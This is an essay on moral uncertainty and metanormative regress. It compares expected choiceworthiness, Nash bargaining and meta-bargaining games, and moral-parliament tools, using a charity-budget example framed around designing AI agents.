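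Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson asked in 2004 which majority rules would survive a vote held under those same rules. They also considered constitutions that require one majority for ordinary decisions and another for changing the rules. In the charity example, if a simple majority could change the rule, T1's 60 delegates could switch from either of the other rules to MEC with equal ranges. If a change required two-thirds of the votes, neither side could make one, so the designer's initial rule would stay. This stability is useful in an AI agent that has to behave predictably, but it doesn't give T2's supporters a reason to accept the rule.

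### Doubts that shrink at each level

The regress may be less of a problem for a single agent, because its doubts about the higher rules can matter less at each level. Suppose the agent treats T1 and T2 points as equal but is unsure how cautious to be. It has credence 0.5 in MEC and 0.5 in a cautious rule that scores an option halfway between its expected choiceworthiness and its lowest score. At the next level, the agent applies both rules to the scores they have just given, and it repeats this step at each higher level.

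| Level | Clinics (MEC, cautious) | Mixed programme (MEC, cautious) | Farm animals (MEC, cautious) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60, 30 | 59, 54.5 | 40, 20 |
| 2 | 45, 37.5 | 56.8, 55.6 | 30, 25 |
| 3 | 41.3, 39.4 | 56.2, 55.9 | 27.5, 26.3 |
| Limit | 40 | 56 | 26.7 |

At the first level, MEC favours the clinics and the cautious rule favours the mixed programme. From the second level on, both favour the mixed programme, so this agent can act without ever becoming certain which rule is correct.

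A fixed-point theorem shows that scores always converge in this way under certain conditions. The agent must be considering a finite number of rules, each of which covers every case and gives results that do not jump when a score changes slightly. The agent must also believe that whichever rule is correct is correct at every level. Whenever the scores for an option differ, its final score must lie strictly between the highest and the lowest. If the levels continue past infinity, the conditions about jumps and about the same rule being correct at every level are unnecessary.

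A further level need not eliminate any option, although Andrew Sepielli hoped in 2014 that each would eliminate at least one. If a fourth option scored 40 on both theories, then at every level MEC would rank the clinics above it and the cautious rule would rank them below it. The clinics and the fourth option are equally good in the limit, but if an agent stopped after any finite number of levels, the two rules would still rank them differently.

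The theorem does not settle most disputes about a moral parliament. It assumes that the scores are already on one scale, but supporters of T1 and T2 may disagree about the exchange rate. It also assumes that none of the moral theories covers uncertainty, which excludes the Jansenists' ethics.

The condition that final scores lie strictly between the extremes also excludes some familiar rules, such as judging each option by its lowest score. If the agent has credence 0.99 in MEC and 0.01 in this rule at every level, the clinics' score falls towards 0 while the mixed programme's falls only to 50. A rule with 1 per cent credence therefore determines the result, which is fanaticism one level up. If the agent also gives some credence to judging options by their highest score, the clinics' lowest and highest scores stay at 0 and 100 at every level.

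In 2014, William MacAskill described a case in which an agent's verdict keeps reversing. The agent has a credence of 18/23 that the first of two acts is better by 1 point and 5/23 that the second is better by 4. It has the same two credences in two rules for handling this uncertainty. After rescaling, the more probable rule favours the second act by 1 point and the less probable rule favours the first by 4. This is the original problem with the acts swapped, so the verdict reverses again at the next level. One of the rules uses the square roots of scores, so how strongly it disagrees with the other depends on the units chosen for the scores. That is a good reason to exclude the rule, but the case shows that convergence requires a common scale at every level.

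Even when the scores converge, the result depends on the agent's credences in the rules, so two designers with different credences may get different results. In the example above, though, any credence above 0.02 in the cautious rule leads to the mixed programme, because the clinics and the mixed programme were almost level under MEC. Designers with credences of 0.1 and 0.9 in that rule would therefore build agents that made the same choice.

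### Bargaining over the bargaining rule

People who disagree could bargain about which bargaining rule to use. Van Damme (1986), in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, analysed a game in which each of two parties names a rule. If their claims under these rules are incompatible, they rule out every outcome that would give either party more than it has just claimed. They then apply the same two rules to the remaining outcomes, and repeat this as often as necessary.

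Suppose T1 and T2 have equal credence and the disagreement point is (0, 0). T1 names the Nash rule, which selects the mixed programme and gives T1 65 points and T2 50. T2 names the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which would give each about 56.5. No use of the budget can give T1 65 points and T2 56.5, so they rule out scores above these and apply their rules again. T1's claim under the Nash rule remains 65, while T2's claim falls to 53.1, then to 51.5 and 50.7, and approaches 50. T2 therefore does no better than if it had also named the Nash rule.

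Van Damme proved that this result holds generally. If both parties name the Nash rule, neither can gain by naming another, and it is the only permitted rule with this property in every two-party bargaining problem. Permitted rules must meet Nash's conditions on rescaling, Pareto-dominated outcomes and equal treatment, and respond in a prescribed way to changes in the parties' attitudes to risk.

The proof supports the Nash rule in a way that the other ways of ending the regress do not, since two parties who want different rules both end up with the Nash rule. Theories with unequal credences do not meet the condition of equal treatment, but Trockel's *A Universal Meta Bargaining Realization of the Nash Solution* extends the approach to any number of parties and lets them name any bargaining rule. If each delegate is treated as a separate party, the result is again the Nash rule, with credences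 as exponents.

However, the parties must first agree to play this game, and other games lead to different bargaining rules. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1997) modifies a similar game so that only the egalitarian rule, which gives the parties equal gains, is an equilibrium in every case. *The Averaging Mechanism* (Naeve-Steinweg, 1997) describes a game in which each party does best by demanding its own favourite outcome, whatever the other does. The result is the discrete Raiffa solution. To find it, the parties average their favourite outcomes, treat the average as the new disagreement point and repeat until no joint gain remains. The table applies the three games to the charity budget with equal credences and a disagreement point of (0, 0).

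| Game | Rule that results | Scores on T1 and T2 | Use of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Damme's | Nash | 65, 50 | All to the mixed programme |
| Naeve-Steinweg's modified game | Egalitarian | 56.5, 56.5 | 87% mixed, 13% farm animals |
| Naeve-Steinweg's averaging game | Discrete Raiffa | 57.5, 55.8 | 88% mixed, 12% farm animals |

T1's supporters have a reason to prefer the first game and T2's supporters the second, so the dispute is now about which game to use, as the regress argument predicts. But little money is now at stake, since every game gives the mixed programme at least 87 per cent of the budget. The egalitarian rule also needs an exchange rate between T1 points and T2 points. If each T2 point counted double, the rule would give T1 about 74 points and T2 about 37.

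Technical reasons can also favour one game over another. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) found that van Damme's version can leave the parties with a Pareto-dominated outcome, and she fixed the problem without changing his conclusion. Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, proposed another procedure for parties who favour different rules. It improves the disagreement point at each stage until no outcome would be better for both. Neither concern involves people or animals, so T1's and T2's supporters could agree about them.

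Believers in T2 who object that the Nash rule ignores the stakes will also object to the condition about rescaling. These games also need an agreed disagreement point. Ehud Kalai and Robert Rosenthal showed in 1978 that parties who choose their own disagreement points under a fixed, well-behaved rule can reach a unique outcome. This settles the disagreement point once a rule is given, but van Damme's game needs the disagreement point in order to settle the rule.

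Vartiainen (2007) derives a solution that selects the agreement and the disagreement point together, by maximising the product of the gains with respect to both. This is closer to what a moral parliament needs. But if option D is available in the charity example, it becomes the disagreement point because it is the worst available outcome on both theories, and the whole budget then goes to farm animals.

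### Choosing the rule before the decisions arise

The delegates' rankings of the rules matched their rankings of the options because they knew which decision the rule would be used to make. They might be fairer if they had to choose a rule for all future decisions without knowing what those decisions would be.

Suppose each future decision is a choice between the option T1 ranks highest and the option T2 ranks highest. In half the decisions, T1 scores its top option 10 points above the other, and T2 scores its own 100 points above. In the other half, these values are reversed. The two theories have the same spread of scores overall, so a broad normalization treats their points as equal. The delegates can choose simple majority voting or a rule that selects the top option of the theory with more at stake.

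| Rule | T1's average score | T2's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, with 60 seats for T1 | 55 | 0 |
| The theory with more at stake decides | 50 | 50 |

T1's delegates still prefer the majority rule because they know they will win every decision under it, even though they do not know which decisions will arise. If neither side knew which theory had 60 seats, each would expect an average of 27.5 points under majority voting and 50 under the other rule, so both would choose the second.

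It is hard to see why the delegates should not know this. The agent uses the parliament to act on its credences, and it has to know them to allocate the seats. It could plan for changes in its credences, but a rational agent cannot expect them to move in a particular direction. If it expected to have a credence of 0.5 in T1 next year, it should have that credence now. T1's delegates could therefore lose their majority, but they should expect to keep 60 seats on average.

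Plant discusses a related problem with delegates who are certain of their own theories. In one example, a philanthropist has credences of 0.4 and 0.6 in two theories and suspects that studying ethics would bring both to 0.5. The delegates who would lose seats have a reason to oppose further study, even if it would improve the philanthropist's judgement. Plant suggests adding some undecided delegates, who could learn from the arguments. They might also be better judges of the parliament's rules, since they would not know which theory they would end up supporting. But someone would have to decide how many to add.

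Choosing in ignorance also requires a view about risk. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own place in it. People who maximise their expected welfare behind the veil will favour utilitarianism, while those who look only at the worst position will favour Rawls's principle of helping the worst off. Delegates choosing a metanormative rule must also decide how cautious to be, which is one of the things they disagree about.

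Ignorance of the future still helps in one way, because delegates who cannot predict a voting rule's effects have more reason to listen to arguments that don't depend on a particular theory. Many arguments about voting rules are of this kind. The Borda rule's sensitivity to near-copies, for example, could hurt either T1 or T2. Ignorance helps less with the exchange rate, because T2's supporters may expect most of the agent's decisions to affect more animals than people.

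### Stopping, and at which level

An AI agent has to act, so its designer must stop the regress somewhere. The stopping point need not be arbitrary if there is a rule that people ought to follow whatever they believe about it. Tarsney (2024) argues in *Metanormative regress* that the regress commits us to at least one such norm, a view philosophers call externalism. He adds that this norm could be a rule for acting under moral uncertainty rather than a first-order theory, such as one about whether animals count. An agent could then be right to follow the rule without first settling its doubts about it.

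Weatherson, Harman and Hedden argue that the true moral theory determines what an agent ought to do, whatever the agent's moral credences. If they are right, there is no correct metanormative rule to disagree about, and so no regress.

The dispute is partly about whether moral doubt is like not knowing if it will rain. Those who believe in metanormative rules think that someone can choose sensibly in either case. The sceptics may accept this for the weather but deny it for ethics. They have several reasons:

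- Harman argues that ignorance of moral truth does not excuse wrongdoing. People who do terrible things out of sincere moral conviction are still to blame, so their beliefs do not determine what they ought to do.
- Weatherson argues that a good person cares about things like other people's suffering, and that caring about doing right as such is a kind of fetish.
- Hedden doubts that anyone can state a satisfactory rule. He used his population example to show how badly MEC, an obvious candidate, can go wrong.

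Among the replies that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt cite, MacAskill and Ord defend the parallel with ordinary risk, and Sepielli responds to the charge of fetishism. A person who avoids meat because animals' suffering might matter can be moved by that suffering rather than by an abstract wish to do right. Harman's argument concerns blame, but a choice can be sensible or reckless whether or not anyone deserves blame for it. Hedden's objection is harder to dismiss because many rules have turned out to have serious faults, but it may show only that the subject is difficult.

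The mixed programme is not the best option on T1 or on T2, so an agent that is certain that either T1 or T2 is true knows that the true theory does not recommend funding it. If, as the sceptics hold, the only relevant sense of "ought" is what the true theory recommends, the agent has to rule out the mixed programme and fund clinics or farm animals, at the risk of a very bad result. Many people would think the mixed programme a reasonable choice for an unsure agent. The sceptics can reply that choosing it is a mistake, though a safe one, but a designer might still want the agent to choose it.

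Although scepticism ends the regress, it too gives the designer no usable instructions, because T1's and T2's supporters still disagree about which theory is true.

Plant considers whether bargaining between a person's internal delegates avoids the regress. Each delegate is defined as certain of its theory, so it makes no sense to ask what a delegate should do when unsure. But the person who appoints the delegates may still be unsure whether to use bargaining, MEC or My Favourite Theory. In a table comparing the three, Plant says that MEC avoids the regress and My Favourite Theory does not, and he puts a question mark beside bargaining. He doesn't explain his verdict on MEC, and it seems too generous. Someone can doubt MEC as easily as any other rule, and using MEC to choose between rules would again require a common scale.

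If a designer has to stop somewhere, they have a practical reason to prefer a level at which people's positions do not depend on their first-order views. The choice between the Nash rule and its closest rivals may be at such a level. The choices of disagreement point and exchange rate are not, so a designer who fixes them takes a side in the dispute about animals.

### What it costs when agents follow different rules

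Designers who work separately may settle on different rules, and their agents may have to deal with each other. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues studied agents that want to cooperate but disagree about what counts as a fair agreement in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). For example, two companies might train negotiating agents without first agreeing on the principles the agents will follow.

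The simplest case is a game in which two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 points and the second gets 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. An agent that maximises the total chooses B, for a total of 5 rather than 4. An agent that wants to help whoever is worse off chooses S. Under the Nash rule, the players decide between B and S by tossing a coin they can both see, which gives them 3 and 1.5 points on average. Each principle is reasonable, but when an agent that maximises the total meets one that helps the worse off, both get nothing.

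Stastny and colleagues trained agents in four environments. Two were versions of familiar tests of cooperation, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which there is one obvious way to cooperate, and agents trained separately usually still cooperated. The other two were a repeated version of the game above and a game in which two agents collect coins on a grid. Performance in these fell slightly when separately trained agents pursued the same standard of fairness, and sharply when they pursued different ones. In the coin game, some agents also mistook the other's attempt to be fair for cheating and punished it.

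The same thing could happen with the charity budget. Suppose two AI agents control it jointly and can spend the money only if they name the same programme. Both have credences of 0.6 in T1 and 0.4 in T2, but one uses MEC with equal ranges and the other uses the Nash rule from (0, 0). The first names the clinics and the second names the mixed programme, so the money isn't spent and nobody gets any help. The agents agree about ethics, so the loss comes entirely from the difference between their rules.

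To reduce such losses, Stastny and colleagues built agents that accept several standards of fairness. When an agent detects that the other is following a different standard, it picks again at random from its own list. It punishes only behaviour it classifies as cheating. Coordination then failed only if the two agents' lists had no standard in common. In the simple game, two agents that both accept B and S, and choose between them at random each round until they match, would lose one round on average.

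However, flexible agents can be exploited. If the first player accepts either standard and the second insists on S, they settle on S, and the first player gets 2 points a round when it could have had 4. A designer who expects their agent to meet flexible agents therefore has a reason to make it stubborn, although two stubborn agents that insist on different standards get nothing. Stastny and colleagues regard this trade-off as fundamental.

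The researchers tested only pairs of agents that knew each other's rewards, and they wrote the lists of standards in advance. They suggest training agents to discuss which principles should govern an agreement, and they define higher-order norms for resolving disagreements about norms. Agents could disagree about those too, but they don't need to agree on every standard to avoid the worst losses. If the agent that used MEC also accepted the Nash rule, the money would go to the mixed programme, and T1 would get 65 points instead of the zero it would get in a stalemate.

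## How much disagreement is left

Agents that agree about ethics can still choose different programmes because they follow different rules, and agents built on different ethical views sometimes fund the same thing. To find out whether a parliament narrows disagreement, we need to measure how far apart the agents' choices are with and without it.

One way to measure the remaining disagreement is to take the actions that the agents would choose and, for each theory, subtract the lowest score it gives them from the highest. If one agent funds the clinics and another funds farm animals, the gap is 100 points on T1 and 100 on T2. If both fund the mixed programme, it is zero on both. Keeping the two gaps separate avoids having to convert T2 points into T1 points. A small gap means only that the agents agree, not that they choose well, since a rule that always closed hospitals would also reduce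 both gaps to zero.

### Different credences, one rule

Suppose one designer has credences of 0.6 in T1 and 0.4 in T2, and another has the reverse. The table shows what their agents do with the charity budget if both follow the same rule.

| Rule | Agent with 0.6 in T1 | Agent with 0.4 in T1 | Gap on T1 | Gap on T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | A | C | 100 | 100 |
| MEC, equal ranges | A | C | 100 | 100 |
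| Each theory spends its share | 60% A, 40% C | 40% A, 60% C | 20 | 20 |
| Nash, starting from those shares | 94% B, 6% A | 69% B, 31% C | 22 | 19 |
| Nash from (0, 0) | B | 80% B, 20% C | 13 | 10 |
| Approval at 50 per cent | B | B | 0 | 0 |

MEC does not narrow the disagreement here and can widen it. If the designers' credences in T1 are 0.60 and 0.58, both fund the clinics under My Favourite Theory. Under MEC, the first funds the clinics and the second funds the mixed programme, and these choices differ by 35 points on T1 and 50 on T2.

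The Nash rule does better because a small difference in credence never makes a large difference to the budget. As the credence in T1 rises from 0 to 0.5, the rule moves money from farm animals to the mixed programme. All the money stays there until the credence reaches 0.65, when the rule starts moving it to the clinics.

Most of the narrowing comes from dividing the budget by credence, which brings the gap between the two agents down to 20 points on both theories before any bargaining. Bargaining from there hardly changes the gap, but it raises the first agent's scores from 60 and 40 to about 67 and 47, and the second's from 40 and 60 to about 45 and 66.

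If the budget can't be divided, a lottery has to replace the split. The expected gap is still 20 points, but two agents that draw separately have a 52 per cent chance of doing opposite things.

All these results depend on each designer giving the other's theory a reasonable credence. If the designers' credences in T1 are 0.9 and 0.1, the gaps under the Nash rule from (0, 0) are 77 and 76 points. If each designer is certain of their own theory, the gaps are 100 points, the same as with no parliament.

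### One set of credences, different rules

Suppose both designers have credences of 0.6 in T1 and 0.4 in T2 but choose different rules. MEC can select any of the three programmes, depending on the exchange rate, and so can the Nash rule, depending on the disagreement point. The gap between the selected programmes can again be as large as 100 points on each theory. Two designers who agree on how likely each theory is can therefore select programmes as far apart as those chosen by two people who follow opposite theories.

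The gap is much smaller if both designers use a bargaining rule and start either from each theory's worst outcome or from the 60–40 lottery. The Nash rule and the adjusted Kalai–Smorodinsky rule then give T1 between 65 and 68 points and T2 between 45 and 50.

None of these rules funds option D, the plan to close hospitals, because the other three programmes are all better under T1 and none is worse under T2. This does not narrow the disagreement, since D would not have been funded under either theory alone.

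The guarantee is also weaker than it seems. If each theory's share is allocated according to that theory's own scores, and the variant of D that scores −200 on T1 and 101 on T2 is available, T2's 40 per cent will go to that variant and the overall T1 score will fall to −20. Szabo and Modgil show that an agent whose credences depend on the circumstances can even reject an option that every theory ranks higher.

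### A parliament of effective altruists

The charity budget example has only two theories and three options. Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool, released in July 2024, allows a larger test. The tool describes a worldview with numbers from 0 to 1 for the weight it gives to different beneficiaries, present and future people, preventing harm and creating benefits, and values such as pleasure or justice. A separate setting describes how the worldview handles risk.

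The tool contains 19 hypothetical projects, including health, arts and animal charities and efforts to prevent global catastrophes. Each project has a scale, which is how much good it would probably do if it succeeded, assuming all its effects are valued. It also has a breakdown of who benefits and how, and probabilities of failing, backfiring or succeeding spectacularly. The tool combines these numbers with the worldview's weights to score the project.

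To model the effective altruism community, Rethink Priorities used a 2019 survey that asked members which moral view they identified with most. About 67 per cent chose utilitarianism, 12 per cent another form of consequentialism, 8 per cent virtue ethics and 3.5 per cent duty-based ethics. Utilitarians of various kinds therefore got two-thirds of the seats. A quarter of those seats went to negative utilitarians, who want to reduce suffering but see no value in adding pleasure. The other delegates included a large egalitarian group, which represented members whose main concern is the treatment of animals.

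The delegates divided a budget between nine of the projects, three each from global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risk.

| Method | What it funded |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Mainly projects on global catastrophic risk |
| MEC | Shrimp welfare and AI safety |
| Ranked choice voting | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | A wide range, with little for global health |
| Moral Marketplace | The widest range |
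| Nash bargaining | Almost the same as the Moral Marketplace |

Ranked choice voting repeatedly eliminates the project with the fewest first-choice votes and transfers those votes until one project has a majority. In the tool, it always funds a single project. The tool's version of the Moral Marketplace leaves out bargaining but gave similar results to Nash bargaining because deals were rare. Two worldviews with different favourites will usually compromise only on a project that each considers more than half as good as its favourite.

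Rethink Priorities concluded that the recommendations "vary dramatically" with the method, which leaves a donor unsure about methods as well as worldviews. *Metanormative Methods* adds that uncertainty about methods does not appear to be any smaller than uncertainty about ethics. This judgement is informal, because the tool's designers did not calculate how much the allocations would have differed if each had been based on a single worldview. But the table shows that the choice of method can determine whether shrimp get all the money or none of it.

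The results also depend on facts about the projects. One of them, the Cassandra Fund, raises awareness of threats to humanity's survival in order to get safety laws passed. By default, its scale is over 1,000 times that of a tuberculosis project. In a parliament with equal numbers of delegates for every worldview, it still does badly under MEC, Nash bargaining and approval voting. If its scale is ten times larger, MEC and Nash bargaining favour it, but approval voting doesn't.

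These results are not strong evidence about real decisions. Rethink Priorities invented the projects and picked default scales that made each worldview's rankings look intuitive. Its staff discussed the scores for many hours and found it hard to agree. The survey covered one mostly utilitarian community and did not measure how unsure each person was.

### Where the methods agreed

Rethink Priorities later let users adapt the tool with a spreadsheet and built more parliaments for particular problems. Two of these show that the same method can behave quite differently on different problems. *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, by Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues, divides a budget between five responses to COVID-19 using six equally represented worldviews. The worldviews include a utilitarian one, a libertarian one and one that gives priority to whoever is in the most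 immediate danger. The other parliament, on animal welfare, uses worldviews that differ in how they weigh different species and in how cautious they are.

| Method | COVID-19 projects | Farmed animals |
|---|---|---|
| MEC | Vaccine research only | Not reported |
| Borda | Vaccine outreach | Shrimp |
| Approval | Vaccine outreach and research | A range, close to the bargaining result |
| Maximin | A nearly even split | Chickens only |
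| Moral Marketplace | A range, but no mask mandates | A range of species |
| Nash bargaining | A range of projects | Chickens, shrimp and insects, but not fish |

Maximin chooses the allocation with the highest score for the least satisfied worldview. It produced one of the most even allocations for COVID-19 and one of the most extreme for animals. The two bargaining methods consistently spread the money. Approval voting also spread it for animals, but for COVID-19 only half the delegates approved the winning allocation.

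The COVID-19 results in the table assume that every pound does as much good as the last. When Clatterbuck and colleagues assumed diminishing returns instead, all the methods spread the money more evenly. Most of them split it almost equally among a set of maternal health projects with similar scores.

The charity budget shows how large this effect can be. Suppose only clinics and farm animals are available, and the good each does grows with the square root of the money it gets. MEC then gives the clinics 69 per cent of the budget if the credence in T1 is 0.6, and 31 per cent if it is 0.4. The gap on each theory falls from 100 points to about 28, although the rule and the credences are unchanged. Some of the agreement between methods therefore comes from the charities' diminishing returns rather than from the parliament.

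Clatterbuck and colleagues also changed the number of delegates for each worldview. With more utilitarians and "social engineers", who want to transform health systems for the benefit of future people, nearly all the methods favoured vaccine research. Allocations under the bargaining methods changed least because minorities kept control of part of the budget. Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* says that the allocations changed less dramatically than one might have expected. This fits the calculation for the two designers, in which most of the narrowing came from dividing the budget by credence.

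A parliament based on the work of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, comes closest to the dispute between T1 and T2. Rethink Priorities compared GiveWell's own moral weights with a version that also counts the suffering of farmed animals.

| Charity | Score with GiveWell's weights | Score when farmed animals count |
|---|---|---|
| MiracleFeet (treats club foot in children) | 1,299 | 1,169 |
| Malaria drugs for children | 1,106 | 998 |
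| Heifer International (gives families farm animals) | 826 | 366 |
| Contraception | 454 | 419 |

With GiveWell's weights alone, MEC gives Heifer International about 18 per cent of the money. Heifer gets less when half the delegates count farmed animals, and less still under maximin. The Moral Marketplace's result is similar to MEC's. But the two worldviews agree on the best two charities before any voting or bargaining, because none of the four charities works mainly for animals. If the list included a good animal charity, the worldviews would probably disagree about which charity was best.

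Rethink Priorities describes these parliaments as a proof of concept. The COVID-19 projects are invented and all have the same scale. The GiveWell parliament uses real charities, but people still had to convert the evidence into scores. In the COVID-19 parliament, the shares of the antiviral project's benefits that go to different income or advantage groups add up to 0.9 instead of 1, an error that could change a close result.

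### Averaging the methods

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) announced the Cross-Cause Fund, which distributes real donations among existing charitable funds. Because Rethink Priorities is uncertain which method to use, it divides the whole budget by each of six methods and averages the results, weighted by its credence in each method. Its *Methodology* acknowledges that the choice of method affects the result and has no settled answer.

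Averaging narrows disagreement. Suppose two designers are choosing between three rules: MEC with equal ranges, which funds the clinics; the Nash rule from (0, 0), which funds the mixed programme; and MEC with T2's scores doubled, which funds farm animals. One designer has credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in these rules, and the other has 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If each designer's agent followed the rule its designer favours, the agents' choices would differ by 100 points on each theory. If each agent instead averaged the three allocations, weighted by its designer's credences, they would differ by 30.

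But averaging good allocations can produce a bad one. With equal credence in the three rules, each programme gets a third of the money, which scores 55 points on T1 and 50 on T2. Giving everything to the mixed programme would score 65 on T1 and the same 50 on T2. The loss may be smaller in the Cross-Cause Fund, where the model assumes diminishing returns, which already favour spreading the money.

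The weights on the methods are also open to dispute, just like the credences in the theories.

### Which compromise people prefer

Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest asking people which methods they find fairest. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) studied a related question by asking people to choose between the results of the utilitarian sum, which adds up each group's benefits, and those of the Nash product, which multiplies them.

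Participants imagined that their local health department was considering three proposals affecting three groups of equal size. The proposals might shorten waits or journeys, lengthen lives, or reduce the cost of a medical visit. In one case, the savings on a visit were as follows:

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
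| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The second proposal has the largest sum and the third has the largest product. Participants had to say which proposal was the "best compromise". Some saw a bar chart in which the proposal with the largest sum had the largest area, some saw a three-dimensional chart in which the proposal with the largest product had the largest volume, and others saw both charts or neither.

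The participants were adults in the United States, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Only 646 of 3,239 people passed the test on reading the charts that was required to take part. The main results come from 18 cases in which the rules disagreed and 11 in which they agreed.

| Charts shown | Chose the product's answer | Chose the sum's answer | Chose the shared answer when the rules agreed |
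|---|---|---|---|
| Areas | 165 of 216 (76%) | 26 of 216 (12%) | 97 of 132 (73%) |
| Volumes | 145 of 216 (67%) | 38 of 216 (18%) | 85 of 132 (64%) |
| Both | 158 of 216 (73%) | 24 of 216 (11%) | 100 of 132 (76%) |
| Neither | 116 of 216 (54%) | 37 of 216 (17%) | 56 of 132 (42%) |

Guessing would have produced about 33 per cent in every column. People preferred the answer given by the product even when the chart was designed to display the sum. Without charts, they chose the shared answer only slightly more often than chance, so many probably found the numbers hard to compare.

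Moore and colleagues gave the same cases to language models, replacing the charts with written descriptions of the calculations. When the rules disagreed, GPT-4 chose the product's answer in 255 of 288 responses and never chose the sum's. Claude 3 Opus chose the product's answer in 260 of 285 responses and the sum's in two. But when the rules agreed, the two models chose the shared answer only about half the time, compared with 64 per cent for people. GPT-4 did better when the benefits varied more widely. The models may have been picking the proposal that seemed most equal. They are now old, but the result is a reason not to use a model to judge compromises just because it agrees with people on cases where the rules disagree.

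People may have been doing the same. Moore and colleagues also tested a sum with a penalty for inequality, and people preferred the Nash product whenever the two rules gave different results. However, at penalty weights of 0.2 and 0.3, the rules gave the same result in every case, so the experiment can't show which one people were using. Asking participants for the "best compromise" may also have encouraged them to look for an even split, and they might have answered differently if asked which proposal was right.

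The experiment also fixed the disagreement point by measuring every benefit from zero. If a failure to agree instead cost each group $200 a visit, the gains would be $201, $301 and $301 from the second proposal and $251 each from the third. The second proposal would then have the larger product as well as the larger sum, so the Nash rule would select it. People's preference for the third proposal therefore matches the Nash rule only for some disagreement points.

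Moore and colleagues applied both rules to three existing collections of moral judgements. The rules disagreed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases in the largest collection, or about 1.5 per cent, and in about 1 per cent or less of the cases in the others. The choice between the rules may matter more than these rates suggest, because the scores in the examples from the largest collection all lie between 1 and 2, and sums and products rank most options alike over such a short range. In randomly generated cases with scores from 1 to 101, the rules disagreed 17 per cent of the time.

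### Rules named after moral theories

The names of these rules suggest that choosing between them repeats the original ethical disagreement. One is the utilitarian sum. The other is the Nash product, which Moore and colleagues treat as a rule for contractualists, who think morality depends on what people could agree to. Moore and colleagues also test maximin, which they name after Rawls.

A single formula covers all three. Adapted to credences, it chooses the option with the highest value of

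Σ c(t) × t(a)^(1 − α) / (1 − α), summed over all theories t.

α measures how strongly the rule avoids unequal results. When α is 0, the formula is the utilitarian sum. When α is 1, logarithms replace the powers and the result is the Nash product. As α grows without limit, the rule approaches maximin. Choosing α therefore looks like choosing between moral theories.

If the parties are groups of people, their disagreement largely moves into the choice of α. A utilitarian has a reason to want α to be 0 and a Rawlsian has a reason to want it very high, which is relocation in the strict sense. If the parties are theories in one agent's head, the names of the rules are misleading. Utilitarianism requires adding up people's welfare, not the scores of moral theories, so a utilitarian can accept the Nash rule for dealing with doubt. A rule's name also doesn't show which side it favors on animals,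 because T1 and T2 could both be utilitarian theories that disagree only about whose welfare counts.

The charity budget also changes little across a wide range of α. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, and both theories' scores running from 0 to 100, the clinics get all the money when α is 0. The mixed programme gets all of it when α is between about 0.19 and 2.5, and 87 per cent under maximin. A contractualist and a Rawlsian could therefore disagree about the rule and still spend most of the budget in the same way. But every value of α except 1 still requires an exchange rate, and changing that rate could change where the money goes.

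### When disagreement narrows

The results in these examples depend largely on the mixed programme. If a programme scores the same on both theories, funding it can beat splitting the money on both theories only if it scores more than 50. Rethink Priorities expects few such programmes when one worldview favours animals, another favours people alive now and another favours future generations. Each worldview gives strong reasons to help its own group, and the best projects for one group usually do little for the others. An ordinary alternative is enough to beat splitting the money if the favourite projects undo each other, as fertility treatment and contraception did in the Procreation case.

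Combining decisions can also create a compromise where none existed, as in Jenny's case. Suppose two agents, with credences in T1 of 0.6 and 0.4, each face the same two choices between T1's favourite option and T2's. T1 gains 100 points if its option is chosen in the first choice and 20 if it is chosen in the second. For T2, the gains are 20 and 100. Applying the Nash rule to each choice separately, with each theory's worst outcome as the disagreement point, produces a lottery for each choice. Each theory's expected gain then differs by 24 points between the two agents. If the rule is applied to both choices together, both agents choose T1's option in the first and T2's in the second. Each theory gains 100 points under either agent, so the gap disappears.

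Deals over time give worldviews more opportunities to bargain. Besides trades between periods like Lloyd's, Rethink Priorities describes wagers that depend on how the world turns out. For example, a worldview focused on the long-term future might get extra money for AI projects now and promise money to global health if AI doesn't advance rapidly. Wagers might be among the most common bargains because they don't require a project that both sides like, but the tool can't model them. They also depend on the agent keeping its promises after its circumstances change.

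Finally, the designers have to accept the same rule and the same disagreement point. Suppose they both use the Nash rule, but each picks a disagreement point that suits their own theory. The designer with a credence of 0.6 in T1 starts from an existing programme that scores 75 on T1 and 10 on T2. The other starts from one that scores 10 on T1 and 75 on T2. The first designer's agent gives 59 per cent of the budget to clinics and the rest to the mixed programme. The second's gives 71 per cent to farm animals and the rest to the mixed programme. The gaps are now 67 and 65 points, up from 13 and 10 when both designers started from (0, 0).
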